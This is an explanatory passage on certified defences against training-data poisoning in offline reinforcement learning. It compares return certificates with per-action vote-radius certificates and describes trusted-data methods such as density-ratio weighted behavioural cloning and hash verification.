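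A return certificate also requires access to the environment. COPA uses it to determine where each possible action leads, and Liu and colleagues use it to run 500 test episodes. But a user who has that access and already holds a poisoned dataset could directly measure the return of the policy trained on it. Return certificates are therefore most useful for comparing training procedures before an attack happens.

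Certificates for single actions are easier to use because they require only the state and the votes. They also apply to a dataset that may already be poisoned. If the vote on that dataset has a radius of 8, every dataset within eight changes of it gives the same action. That includes the clean original if the attacker made at most eight changes, so the user can conclude that such an attacker didn't cause the action.

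Some newer defences instead rely on trusted data. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier on a small vetted reference set and gives more weight to trajectories that resemble that set. In *dataRLsec*, Pandian (2026) combines this method with hash verification for medical data. A hash can reveal changes made to a file after the hash was recorded, but not data that were false when collected.
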